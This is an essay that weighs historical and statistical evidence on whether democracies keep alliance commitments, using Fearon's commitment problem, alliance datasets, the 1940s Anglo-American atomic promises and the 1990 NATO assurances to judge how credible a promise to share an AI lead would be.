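# Are Democracies Reliable Allies? The Evidence, and What It Implies for Promises to Share an AI Lead

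## What it means for an ally to be reliable

An ally is reliable if it does what it promised when the promise comes due. Political scientists have tried since the 1980s to measure how often states do this, and one of their longest disputes is whether democracies do so more often than other states. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) reports the general view today that democracies form longer-lasting alliances and honour them at higher rates than autocracies. It then asks why the NATO members most exposed to Russia have so little faith in NATO's promise to defend them.

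The dispute now also matters for promises to share a lead in artificial intelligence. Suppose a democracy, most likely the United States, is getting far ahead of everyone else and promises other governments that it will later share some of the wealth, access to the systems, or a say in who controls them. Governments may be content to stay behind if they believe the promise, but if they doubt it they may race to build their own systems or, in the worst case, try to stop the leader by force. They have to decide years before the promise is to be carried out, and their best evidence is whether democracies have kept their earlier promises.

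### The commitment problem

The difficulty would exist even if the leader sincerely meant to keep its promise. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when some bargain would leave both better off. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, which arises when a promise is worth making now but the promiser will have reason to break it later.

He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would benefit from a deal to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings sustain cooperation in many other settings, but they do not help here, because a gunslinger killed for trusting the other cannot retaliate.

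A simplified version of Fearon's bargaining model shows how a shift in power does the same damage. Two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and B loses 10 whoever wins. While the two are evenly matched, B expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so A has to leave it at least 40 and promises to do so permanently. Then A acquires better weapons, and its chance of winning rises to 90 per cent. B now expects 10 − 10 = 0 from fighting and would accept any division. A would have to give up 40 to keep its promise, and no court will enforce it. B can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while the odds are still even, though neither state has hidden anything or changed its motives.

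*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between the United States and China, concludes that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when their survival is at stake.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are less pessimistic. They study a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of its rivals. They concede that such a promise is very hard to make believable if everyone is certain that America will gain overwhelming power. But rivals may doubt that such power is possible, that America is on course to get it, or that America would use it against them, and a rival in doubt needs less reassurance. A rival may also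 expect to catch up, in which case the promise has to hold only for a while. Their analysis seems a better guide to promises to share than *The Manhattan Trap*, which reaches its conclusion by assuming that survival is at stake. That is not always true of a promise to share medicines or computing power.

Patell and Guest also distinguish two things that can go wrong between when a promise is made and when it must be kept. The leader's power may grow, as A's does above, until penalties that seem heavy today seem trivial. Its intentions may also change, because officials change their minds or are replaced. Democracies replace officials on a regular schedule, so studies of elections and alliances are relevant to promises about AI.

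### What allies promise one another

Most promises between states are hard to study because governments give assurances in private and observers disagree about what a speech committed anyone to. Alliances are the best-measured exception. Governments write them down and sign them on a known date, and when war comes, the public can see whether the signatories acted as they had agreed. The record is also long. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, counts 265 defence alliances formed between 1816 and 2003, 161 of them in 1945 or later. Keeping an alliance promise can also mean going to war, which makes breaking it tempting.

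In this literature, an alliance is a written agreement between states to help one another in war, stay neutral, not attack one another, or consult in a crisis. Alignment is cooperation without such an agreement. Williams's *Alliances and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of Israel, which people often call an ally of the United States although the two have no formal military treaty in force.

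The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) project sorts alliance promises into five kinds, and one treaty can contain several. The definitions below follow the Quality of Government Institute (QoG) at the University of Gothenburg, which republishes the data.

- Defence: to fight for a partner if someone attacks its territory or sovereignty. An alliance with this obligation is a defence pact.
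- Offence: to fight alongside a partner even when nobody has attacked it.
- Neutrality: not to join or help a partner's enemy in a war.
- Non-aggression: not to use force against the partner.
- Consultation: to talk in a crisis, with the aim of acting together.

ATOP's coders are strict about vague language. QoG's *Neutrality Obligation* does not count a general pledge to stay out of any coalition against the partner, and QoG's *Non-Aggression Obligation* does not count a statement that the parties respect one another's sovereignty or that their friendship is perpetual. A government's declaration that AI should benefit all of humanity is similarly vague, and by these standards it promises nothing that anyone could later check.

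Even a firm obligation usually applies only in certain events. The event that triggers it under the treaty's wording is called the casus foederis. When the United States joined the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) in the 1950s, it limited its duty to fight to cases of communist aggression. India attacked Pakistan, another member, in 1971. India was not a communist aggressor, so the United States broke no SEATO promise by staying out. According to Storm, however, a separate 1959 agreement between Washington and Pakistan did cover the defence of Pakistan in that war, so the decision to stay out was open to challenge under that agreement.

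Governments still disagree about what a reliable ally must do. In 2026 President Trump demanded that NATO members help the United States open the Strait of Hormuz. After some refused, he told them on 31 March to fight their own battles. The South Dakota Humanities Council's *Does a President's War of Choice Obligate Treaty Partners* considers whether members of a defence alliance owe anything to an ally that started the war itself. Counting which allies joined a war would class the others as unreliable, regardless of whether the treaty required them to join.

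Limited promises of this kind are common. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) use the ATOP alliance dataset to show that 45 per cent of defence pacts apply only in specified circumstances. Of the alliances signed between 1815 and 2003 that require military coordination against an adversary, 32 per cent contain only a promise to consult. Britain and France made such a promise in 1912. They agreed that their military staffs would plan together and that the two governments would discuss joint action in a crisis, but they explicitly did not commit themselves to fight. Britain could have stayed out of the war in 1914 without violating that agreement.

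### Lasting and fighting

Researchers measure reliability in two main ways. The first is alliance duration, which is how long the agreement stays in force, whether or not anyone ever tests it. The second is fulfilment, which is whether an ally does what the treaty requires when its obligations come due. Failing to do so is a violation. To measure fulfilment, researchers take a list of wars, find the belligerents' alliances, and read each treaty to see whether the war triggered it. Each triggered promise counts as one performance opportunity, and researchers check whether the ally fought or stayed out as promised.

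A pact can score well on duration and badly on fulfilment, or the reverse. For example, Norland and Sudland might sign a defence pact in 1900. If a neighbour invades Norland in 1930 and Sudland doesn't help, Norland may still keep the pact because it has no better ally. If the pact then runs until 1960, it will have lasted sixty years with a fulfilment rate of zero out of one. If the two countries instead sign in 1910, Sudland fights for Norland in 1912, and they let the pact lapse after winning the war in 1914, the pact has a perfect fulfilment record but lasts only four years.

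Treaties can last while their members disagree about what they mean. The Lieber Institute at West Point observes that five Indo-Pacific defence arrangements remain in force, and that disputes over what help they require, and where, have persisted too.

A promise to share an AI lead must both last and be kept. It must survive several changes of government, as a long-lived alliance does, and the leader must then hand over something valuable, as an ally does in war. Evidence on how long alliances last helps predict whether the promise will still exist when it matters, but only evidence on whether allies fulfil their commitments helps predict whether the leader will share.

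### The data and how to read them

Two datasets supply nearly all the evidence. The older comes from the Correlates of War project, which has data on wars, alliances and state power from 1816 onward. Singer and Small (1984), in *Annual Alliance Membership Data, 1815-1965*, covered the alliance memberships of 157 nations. The project's *Alliances (v3.03)* sorts treaties into three classes: defence pacts, neutrality or non-aggression pacts, and ententes, which commit the members only to consult. The other dataset, Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP), now covers 1815 to 2018 and also records the conditions and exceptions in each treaty. The choice of dataset matters a good deal because those details affect whether a state counts as having broken its promise. Studies from the 1980s had found that allies kept their word in only about a quarter of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell,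 in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), argued that earlier researchers had blamed states for breaking promises they never made. They checked what each treaty required and found that allies kept their word about three quarters of the time.

Most researchers use the Polity score to decide which states are democracies. It rates regimes from −10 (autocratic) to 10 (democratic) according to how they choose their leaders, what constrains those leaders and how open political competition is. Many studies count a score of 6 or more as a democracy, but this cutoff is partly arbitrary. *Why democracies stick together* (Jaeger 2025) treats Imperial Germany as a hard case because it had fair elections, a free press and a parliament that controlled the budget, but that parliament could not dismiss the head of government. Reclassifying Germany also changes the classification of all its alliances.

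Two kinds of claims about democracies are easily confused. A monadic claim is about how democracies behave towards all states, while a dyadic claim is about how they behave towards each other. If only the dyadic claim is true, Japan has some reason to trust an American promise to share AI, but China does not.

Selection effects also distort measured reliability, because the alliances that are tested in war are not typical of all alliances. Suppose there are 100 defence pacts, of which 80 look firm and 20 look doubtful. Aggressors leave the firm ones alone and attack ten members of the doubtful ones, and allies come to the rescue five times. The measured fulfilment rate is 50 per cent, though most of the 100 allies would have fought. In practice, by Storm's count, only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a war that tested them, compared with 53 per cent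 in the preceding period. Selection can also make an ally look more reliable than it is. A government that signs only promises it expects to find convenient will have a good record, but that record will be little guide to how it would treat an inconvenient promise.

Many of the studies report their results as odds ratios, which readers regularly mistake for ratios of probability. The odds of keeping a promise are the number of promises kept divided by the number broken. If democracies keep 80 promises in 100, their odds are 80/20 = 4. If other states keep 60 in 100, theirs are 60/40 = 1.5. The odds ratio is 4/1.5, or about 2.7, although democracies in this example are only a third more likely to keep a promise. The same odds ratio reflects a much smaller difference when other states already keep most of their promises. If they keep 95 in 100, an odds ratio of 2.7 means that democracies keep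 about 98. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that democracies do worse.

### Voters as guarantors, and as the problem

The main theoretical reason to expect democracies to be more reliable allies is audience costs, the loss of support a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. As Chiba and colleagues explain, citizens benefit from their state's reputation for keeping its word, so they have a motive to replace a leader who damages it, and elections make that easy. They also cite some direct evidence, survey experiments by Tomz and Weeks in which people were much more willing to support military action for an ally than for a non-ally. But voters also dislike wars, so a leader whose ally is under attack may lose support whether or not he or she goes to war.

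Fear of punishment seems less likely to make leaders keep promises about AI, at least those they make to rivals. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when doing so seemed to benefit America. Foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them. However, Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei which found that audience costs can make assurances credible. A leader who broke such a promise would therefore probably face some penalty, though it might be too small to prevent the breach.

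For most of the subject's history, writers distrusted democracies because of their voters. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, describes, and then disputes, a long-standing belief that changeable public preferences make it hard for democratic leaders to sustain commitments. The belief goes back at least to Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the Peloponnesian War. In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill the men of Mytilene, an allied city that had revolted, and reopened the question the next day. Thucydides has the politician Cleon, who had proposed the killing, complain that a democracy is incapable of ruling an empire because it cannot stick to a decision. The assembly reversed itself anyway and spared most of the city, so the example also shows a benefit of being able to reconsider.

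In *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville made the complaint more general, arguing that foreign policy calls for secrecy, patience and persistence in a fixed plan, and that democracies are poor at all of these. But one of his own examples suggests that popular feeling doesn't always lead to broken promises. In the 1790s the United States still had a treaty of alliance with France. By his account, the public was eager to join France's war against Britain, and it took all of President Washington's prestige to keep the country neutral.

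George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, instead criticized democracies for reacting to threats too late and then too violently. In *American Diplomacy* (1951) he compared a democracy to a huge prehistoric beast with a tiny brain, which lies in the mud until someone practically cuts off its tail, then thrashes about so blindly that it wrecks its own habitat along with its enemy. An ally of such a country would worry less about betrayal than about help that comes years late and on a larger scale than it wanted.

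## 1943–1999: American promises on atomic research and on NATO expansion

Most alliance promises are about fighting, but a promise to share an AI lead would commit a state to give up part of an advantage. The United States has twice made roughly this kind of promise while it was far ahead. During the Second World War it promised to keep working with Britain, its closest ally, on atomic energy. In 1990 its officials told the Soviet Union, a rival in decline, that NATO would not move east. Governments have since declassified most of the important papers on both promises.

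### Britain and the bomb, 1943–1948

Britain took the atomic bomb seriously before the United States did. In March 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, and the British government soon began a research project code-named Tube Alloys. By 1943 the United States had overtaken Britain and was withholding much of its research from the British.

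Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation at Quebec on 19 August 1943. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) they promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange information fully, but on the design and running of large plants they would exchange only what the committee approved as necessary to finish the project quickly. Because the United States was bearing most of the cost, Churchill also let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain should get after the war.

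Roosevelt and Churchill made a much broader promise on 19 September 1944, when they met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. They agreed in an aide-mémoire, or short written note, that full atomic collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Arneson quotes the note in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum from about 1953.

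Both documents were secret. Roosevelt never submitted either to the Senate, so on the American side they rested on his authority alone. The British classed the first as a treaty. According to the UK Parliament's record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), it came into force on the day of signature, though the government did not print it until 1954. When British officials mentioned the second, the aide-mémoire, in June 1945, two months after Roosevelt's death, American officials could not find their copy, and the British had to send a photocopy. The American original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently misfiled by someone who did not know what Tube Alloys meant.

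The new president, Harry Truman, signed a further statement on 16 November 1945 with Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, and Mackenzie King of Canada. The three leaders said they wanted "full and effective cooperation" and asked the Combined Policy Committee to arrange it. According to Arneson, the committee ran into two difficulties. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register their international agreements, so a new agreement would become public just as the UN was starting to negotiate on international control of atomic energy. Britain had also announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans disliked putting that knowledge in a country so exposed to attack.

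The committee gave up in April 1946, and Attlee appealed to Truman directly. He argued that Britain had stopped its own work during the war for the common effort, so it was entitled to information that would help it catch up. He complained that the Americans cooperated much more on uranium, which benefited them, than on information, which would benefit Britain. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science. He said nobody had told him it meant handing over designs for a plutonium plant, and he had not signed it on that understanding.

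Leeds and colleagues found that allies look more reliable once researchers check what each treaty required, and the same check narrows the case against the United States. It had promised at Quebec to share plant designs only as far as the wartime project needed them, and in November 1945 it had promised little more than to seek an arrangement. Truman's reading of the 1945 statement was ungenerous but possible. His refusal is much harder to reconcile with the 1944 aide-mémoire, which expressly covered military work after the war, and his officials had the British photocopy of it by then.

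Congress then wrote the refusal into the Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946 and is usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The Act created a category of secret "restricted data" and forbade exchanges with other nations on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. It made no exception for Britain, and almost nobody who voted on it knew that Roosevelt had promised one. Churchill said in the House of Commons in 1954 that McMahon had since told him there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. McMahon may only have been polite, since Congress was unwilling to trust foreign laboratories after the British arrested one of their own physicists, Alan Nunn May, in March 1946 for passing secrets to Moscow. Truman did know of the wartime promises,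 and he had turned Attlee down more than three months before he signed the Act.

The UN talks that Washington had been anxious to protect produced no agreement. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activity. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No great power would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans should give up their bombs first, and it never accepted the Baruch Plan, so the United States never became bound to disarm. Moscow's objection is easy to understand, because the plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors early on, while American disarmament would come later, at a time that depended largely on American judgement.

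In January 1947 Attlee and a few ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. The American refusal strengthened the case for doing so, although Britain had been planning a production programme since 1945 and might well have gone ahead anyway. That spring the administration finally told the leading members of Congress's atomic energy committee about the Quebec Agreement. They were shocked that Britain had a right to be asked before America used the bomb, which Senator Arthur Vandenberg thought astounding.

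By then Britain could bargain with its uranium. Britain and the United States had split new ore equally since July 1946, and Arneson records that Britain was stockpiling far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. This led to a modus vivendi, or working arrangement, on 7 January 1948, which replaced the Quebec Agreement. Britain lost its say over the use of the bomb, and the United States consistently got most of the ore from then on. In exchange Britain received information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law permitted. Arneson concedes that Britain got less than it wanted, and blames the McMahon Act.

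### The agreement of 1958

Negotiators sought a fuller partnership in 1949, but the talks collapsed early the next year when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on both countries' bomb projects, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Britain continued alone and tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a far more powerful thermonuclear design in November 1957.

By 1957 the United States had much less to lose by sharing atomic research with Britain. The Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in 1953, so the secrecy law was withholding from Britain much that the Soviets already knew. In October 1957 the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and many Americans concluded that they needed their allies' scientists as well as their own. President Eisenhower also wanted to repair relations with Britain after the Suez crisis of 1956, when he forced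 it to abandon its invasion of Egypt. He promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law.

Congress did so the following summer. The amended Act let the president share weapons information with an ally that had already made substantial progress towards developing nuclear weapons, and only Britain qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect on 4 August after a month before Congress. Macmillan called it "the Great Prize". The part covering transfers of nuclear materials and equipment originally ran for limited terms. The governments repeatedly extended it, and in 2024 they removed its expiry date.

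The United States has kept this promise through thirteen presidents, on one of the most sensitive technologies there is. But Britain got the promise only after spending more than a decade and a great deal of money to show that it could manage without American help. An ally that had relied on the 1944 note and built nothing would not have qualified under the 1958 law.

### What Moscow heard in 1990

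The assurances to Moscow promised restraint in the use of power, which is closer to the promises that Patell and Guest study than to a transfer of technology. By early 1990 the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen, and East and West Germany were heading for unification. The Soviet Union still had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in East Germany and, as one of the four main victors of 1945, a legal say in Germany's future. Washington and Bonn wanted a united Germany inside NATO and needed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to agree.

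West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, first proposed a limit on NATO in a speech at the end of January 1990. On 2 February he persuaded James Baker, the American secretary of state, to adopt the idea, and a week later Baker took it to the Kremlin. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990) records that Baker told Gorbachev that if American troops stayed in a Germany within the alliance, neither NATO's jurisdiction nor its forces would move "one inch to the east". He then asked whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO with no American troops, or one tied to NATO with an assurance that the alliance's jurisdiction would not move eastward.

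*Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker* (1990), the Soviet record published by the National Security Archive, includes Gorbachev's immediate reply, which is missing from the released American text. He said the Soviet leadership would think everything over, but "a broadening of the NATO zone is not acceptable". Baker answered, "We agree with that." Gorbachev then said it was impossible to draw a conclusion yet, so the two men parted without a deal.

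The American government dropped the formula almost at once. In *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order*, Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues (2024) review *Not One Inch*, Mary Sarotte's history of these events. Zelikow, who was then responsible for NATO on the National Security Council staff, adds his own recollections. He and his colleagues there saw that a country could hardly be half inside an alliance. They drafted a letter from President George H. W. Bush that replaced the promise with a "special military status" for East Germany, and Baker switched to the new wording as soon as he received it. Chancellor Helmut Kohl of West Germany still used Genscher's version with Gorbachev on 10 February, but abandoned it later that month.

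Gorbachev resisted German membership of NATO until July, when Kohl won him over, largely with money. The two Germanies and the four wartime victors signed the Two Plus Four treaty in Moscow on 12 September. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (1991) contains the text. Until Soviet troops had left, Article 5 allowed only German territorial units outside NATO's command to enter the former East Germany, apart from the Western garrisons already in Berlin. After that, German units assigned to NATO could go there too, but foreign forces and nuclear weapons could not. Article 6 preserved Germany's right to join alliances. The treaty contains no reference to any other country's membership of NATO.

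The negotiators paid close attention to wording, so carelessness does not explain what they left out. The State Department's *September 12 Two-plus Four Ministerial in Moscow*, a cable on the final day, recounts that the ministers could not sign until they had settled the question of what "deployed" meant in Article 5. They added a minute leaving it to the German government to decide reasonably and with regard to everyone's security. The French minister, Roland Dumas, welcomed the document's status as a treaty subject to international law, and his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to put that in the Soviet minutes. Moscow thus had a binding treaty in front of it and a chance to ask for more. The treaty still has force. In 2024 Russia protested that a new German naval headquarters in Rostock, with officers from other NATO countries, breached it, and Germany answered that the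 headquarters was a national one.

### Whether it was a promise

Kramer and Sarotte agree that no deal was struck but disagree about what the Western side said during the talks. *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (Kramer 2009) argues that everyone in February 1990 was talking about East Germany, because nobody could yet imagine NATO expanding further east. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, still existed. Poland's prime minister was so worried about a united Germany that he wanted Soviet troops to stay. No East European official suggested closer ties with NATO until 20 February, when Hungary's foreign minister did, and most people took it for an election ploy.

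Some of Kramer's evidence depends on how one reads a vague phrase. In his version, Gorbachev says that an expansion of NATO's zone "[to the GDR]" would be undesirable, but Kramer added the bracketed words, which refer to East Germany. There are two transcripts of Kohl's meeting the next day. In the West German one, Kohl says that NATO must not extend to the territory of the GDR, while in the Soviet one he says only that it must not expand the sphere of its activity. Kramer calls the difference negligible, but the Soviet wording leaves open whether Kohl meant only East Germany or also countries further east.

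An American cable of 4 February, quoted by Zelikow, is also evidence against the claim that nobody had thought beyond Germany. It reports Genscher's wish to assure the Soviets that NATO would not extend to the GDR "nor anywhere else in Eastern Europe for that matter". Sarotte treats this as a turning point. Zelikow answers that Genscher expected both alliances to dissolve into a new European security system, so he was describing a temporary arrangement and had no policy on who might join NATO later. That explains why Genscher said it, but his words still covered all of Eastern Europe.

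Shifrinson (2016), in *Deal or No Deal*, goes further than Sarotte. He argues that American officials gave the Soviets informal assurances against expansion through the spring, summer and autumn of 1990, well after the February formula had been dropped. As he reads the American archives, the Bush administration presented a future in which NATO would not expand and the Soviet Union would be part of Europe's security arrangements, while quietly keeping other options open. Since diplomats routinely rely on informal assurances, he thinks Russian leaders are essentially right that expansion broke the spirit of the 1990 talks. Trachtenberg (2021), in *The United States and the NATO Non-extension Assurances of 1990*, agrees that the assurances reached beyond Germany but doubts that the Americans meant to deceive anyone.

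Historians disagree about how much these later assurances promised. Baker brought nine of them to Moscow in May 1990, including a transition period without NATO forces in eastern Germany, a reformed NATO and a stronger role for the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the forum to which both blocs belonged. Kramer points out that none of the nine concerned new members. *NATO Expansion* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2017) presents documents from five countries as "a cascade of assurances about Soviet security" that continued into 1991. In one of the plainest, according to the British ambassador's diary, the Soviet defence minister asked Prime Minister John Major in March 1991 about East European interest in joining NATO, and Major told him that nothing of the sort would happen. Major said this six months after the treaty, so Gorbachev cannot have traded German unification for it,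 but it does show a Western leader giving Moscow an answer on the point that Kramer says never came up in the 1990 negotiations.

Gorbachev's accounts of whether the West promised not to expand NATO are inconsistent, so they are weak evidence for either side. As a presidential candidate in 1996, he told the German magazine Stern that Western leaders had "given their word as gentlemen" not to expand, The Moscow Times reported. He made a similar complaint to the newspaper Bild, in an interview reproduced by the Gorbachev Foundation, and accused the Americans of tricking the Russians. In October 2014 he said instead that expansion "was not discussed at all" in those years (NATO 2014). A few weeks later he combined the two positions, saying that nobody had discussed new members while he was in office but that admitting them violated the spirit of what the two sides had agreed about East Germany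 (Gorbachev Foundation 2014).

His successors' behaviour is no more conclusive. In Just Security's *A NATO Promise Not to Enlarge?*, Steven Pifer, who was in Baker's delegation in 1990, notes that Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, never claimed a promise in his talks with President Clinton. Pifer adds that Vladimir Putin first claimed one publicly in 2007, after seven years in office, and suspects that the Kremlin manufactured the grievance at about that time. But Kramer quotes a former Soviet deputy foreign minister making the claim in 1997, and Yeltsin wrote to Clinton in October 1993 that enlargement would violate the spirit of the German treaty. The grievance therefore predates Putin's use of it, though he has exaggerated it far beyond what the records support.

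Yeltsin had a separate reason to feel misled. In October 1993 American officials introduced him to the Partnership for Peace, a program of military cooperation with NATO open to every former Warsaw Pact country, including Russia. The National Security Archive's *Russian president led to believe Partnership for Peace was alternative* cites American records suggesting that he took it as a substitute for NATO enlargement, while the Americans believed they had told him that enlargement would come later. War on the Rocks' *Promises Made, Promises Broken?* (2016) attributes the mixed signals to disagreement within Clinton's government.

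That disagreement ended in late 1994. Zelikow, who accepts Sarotte's dating, says the turning point was a small White House meeting on 21 December, and credits a few officials who wanted to leave a mark on foreign policy after two frustrating years. According to RealClearWorld's *Did the West Betray Russia on NATO Expansion?* (2009), an internal Clinton-era State Department review found no legally binding bar to enlargement. NATO invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1997, and they joined in March 1999.

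The review was right about the law. The United States did not violate the treaty by admitting Poland to NATO, which is the test ATOP's coders would apply, and Sarotte herself calls Putin's version a "betrayal myth". But while seeking a large concession, Western officials also said things in private that a Soviet listener could reasonably take to cover Poland. Readers who count only signed text as a promise will side with Kramer, while those who think governments should also answer for what they lead others to believe will find Shifrinson more persuasive.

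### Why some of these promises held

In both cases, the United States kept some commitments and dropped others, and the differences between the two groups suggest what to look for in the larger datasets. Two cases cannot establish how often democracies keep their promises, especially since historians remember these two because people still argue about them. Both also involve the same democracy, with no autocracy for comparison.

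The commitments that held were in formal, published agreements. Congress changed the law before the United States took on its 1958 obligations, and a ratified treaty limited foreign troops in eastern Germany. The Hyde Park note and Baker's remarks had neither legislation nor a treaty behind them. Secrecy did particular damage in 1946, because Congress could override a promise without knowing that it existed. Formal agreements do not explain everything, though, because governments tend to write down what they already expect to honour. In February 1990 the White House removed the broad wording because it did not want to be held to it.

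A change of government mattered in both cases, but less than it might seem. Truman inherited a promise that Roosevelt had made, and Clinton's team felt no duty to uphold what Bush's team had said. Both fit the theory, which Gartzke and Gleditsch later developed for alliances, that elections weaken informal promises. But Truman also narrowly interpreted a statement he had signed himself five months earlier, and Bush's own staff withdrew Baker's formula on the day Baker offered it.

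The balance of power explains more. Like state B in Fearon's bargaining model, Britain had little left to offer in 1946, because its scientists had already helped to build the bomb. It regained some bargaining power in 1948, when the Americans needed its uranium, and much more in 1958, when it had its own weapons. The Soviet Union had great bargaining power in 1990 because of its troops and legal rights in Germany, but it gave up the rights under the treaty, and Russia withdrew the last of the troops in 1994. Russia therefore had little left to withhold when the Clinton administration settled on enlargement that December.

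By contrast, Kramer finds that Germany met all of the economic obligations to Moscow that it took on in 1990. Kohl had promised about 15 billion marks in grants and credit, chiefly to house and bring home the departing Soviet troops, and the two governments put the terms into bilateral agreements that autumn. Germany met these obligations even though the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991 and the money had become a heavy burden. By then Germany was already united, sovereign and in NATO. The obligations were specific and fell due within a few years, however, and Russian soldiers were still on German soil for most of that time.

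## 1996–2003: Gaubatz and Lipson argue that democracies keep their commitments

Congress overrode one American promise to Britain in 1946 and gave another the force of law in 1958. Writers have long asked whether elections and legislatures more often weaken a country's promises or strengthen them, and for most of that time they answered with anecdotes. Gaubatz opens his 1996 article with two of the older answers. One dates from 411 BC, when a group of oligarchs known as the Four Hundred seized power in Athens and offered peace to the Spartan king Agis. According to Thucydides, they told him he should be readier to deal with them than with "the inconstant commons". Agis marched on the city instead, and the Four Hundred lost power about four months after seizing it.

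Machiavelli thought republics kept their agreements far better than princes, who would break a treaty for a very small advantage. In his *Discourses* he tells how the Athenian statesman Themistocles had a secret plan to destroy the other Greeks' fleet. The assembly sent one trusted man, Aristides, to hear it, and turned it down when he reported that it was very profitable and very dishonest.

Gaubatz sided with Machiavelli and looked for evidence in the record of alliances. In *Reliable Partners*, Lipson (2003) went further and argued that democracies stay at peace with one another because they can trust each other's promises. In a master's thesis, *Are Democracies More or Less Likely to Abrogate Alliances?*, Harrison (2013) sums up Lipson's reasons for this trust as openness, audience costs, continuity of government and constitutional rule. Gaubatz uses versions of all four, and adds that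 public opinion is steadier than critics suppose and that democracies value law for its own sake.

### Steady voters and orderly successions

Gaubatz argues that public preferences may be fairly stable, whereas Tocqueville and Kennan blamed fickle voters for inconsistent foreign policy. Polling supports Gaubatz. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had put to Americans repeatedly in the same words. Opinion on more than half of them had not changed significantly. Individuals often gave different answers from one poll to the next, but their changes largely cancelled out.

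Critics also argue that a democracy's policy can change even when no voter changes their mind. Suppose three equal groups of voters disagree about an alliance. The first prefers keeping it, then renegotiating, then leaving. The second prefers renegotiating, then leaving, then keeping it. The third prefers leaving, then keeping it, then renegotiating. Two of the three groups prefer keeping the alliance to renegotiating it, two prefer renegotiating to leaving, and two prefer leaving to keeping it. Whatever the government does, a majority prefers something else. Gaubatz answers that the same thing can happen in any regime where several people share power, such as a junta or a politburo. His answer defends democracies against the charge that they are especially unreliable, but gives no reason to think they are more reliable than other states. Stable opinion also doesn't help an ally if the public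 has disliked the alliance from the start.

Regular changes of leader are a more serious difficulty, and Gaubatz accepts that they can undermine long-term agreements. He argues, however, that other governments change leaders less often but more abruptly, while in a democracy the civil service and foreign policy institutions stay in place. Russia in 1762 is an extreme example. It was Austria's most powerful partner on the battlefield and had been fighting Prussia for years when Empress Elizabeth died in January. Her successor, Peter III, admired the Prussian king, made peace with him in May and became his ally in June. Peter's wife Catherine overthrew him in July and dropped the new alliance too.

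Lipson devotes a chapter to changes of leader as a cause of war. In his view, democracies have an advantage because everyone knows the rules by which power will pass, and those rules limit how far policy can move in a short time. But an election can also lead a country to abandon its allies. After the Tories won the British election of 1710, they secretly negotiated peace with France, and in 1712 they ordered the British commander in Flanders to avoid battle while his Dutch and Austrian allies were still fighting. Britain was far from democratic by modern standards, but its change of policy followed an orderly election.

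Whether frequent mild changes of leader are safer for a promise than rare violent ones depends on how often they happen and how likely each one is to end the promise. Suppose a democracy changes its leader five times in twenty years, and each new leader has a 5 per cent chance of dropping a given promise. The promise then has about a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of surviving. If an autocracy changes its leader once in that time, with a 30 per cent chance of reversal, its promise has a 70 per cent chance of surviving. But if each new democratic leader has a 10 per cent chance of dropping the promise, the democracy's promise has only a 59 per cent chance. Gaubatz and Lipson give reasons to expect a small chance of reversal at each democratic succession, but those reasons cannot show that it is small enough to make democracies more reliable.

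### Open politics and audience costs

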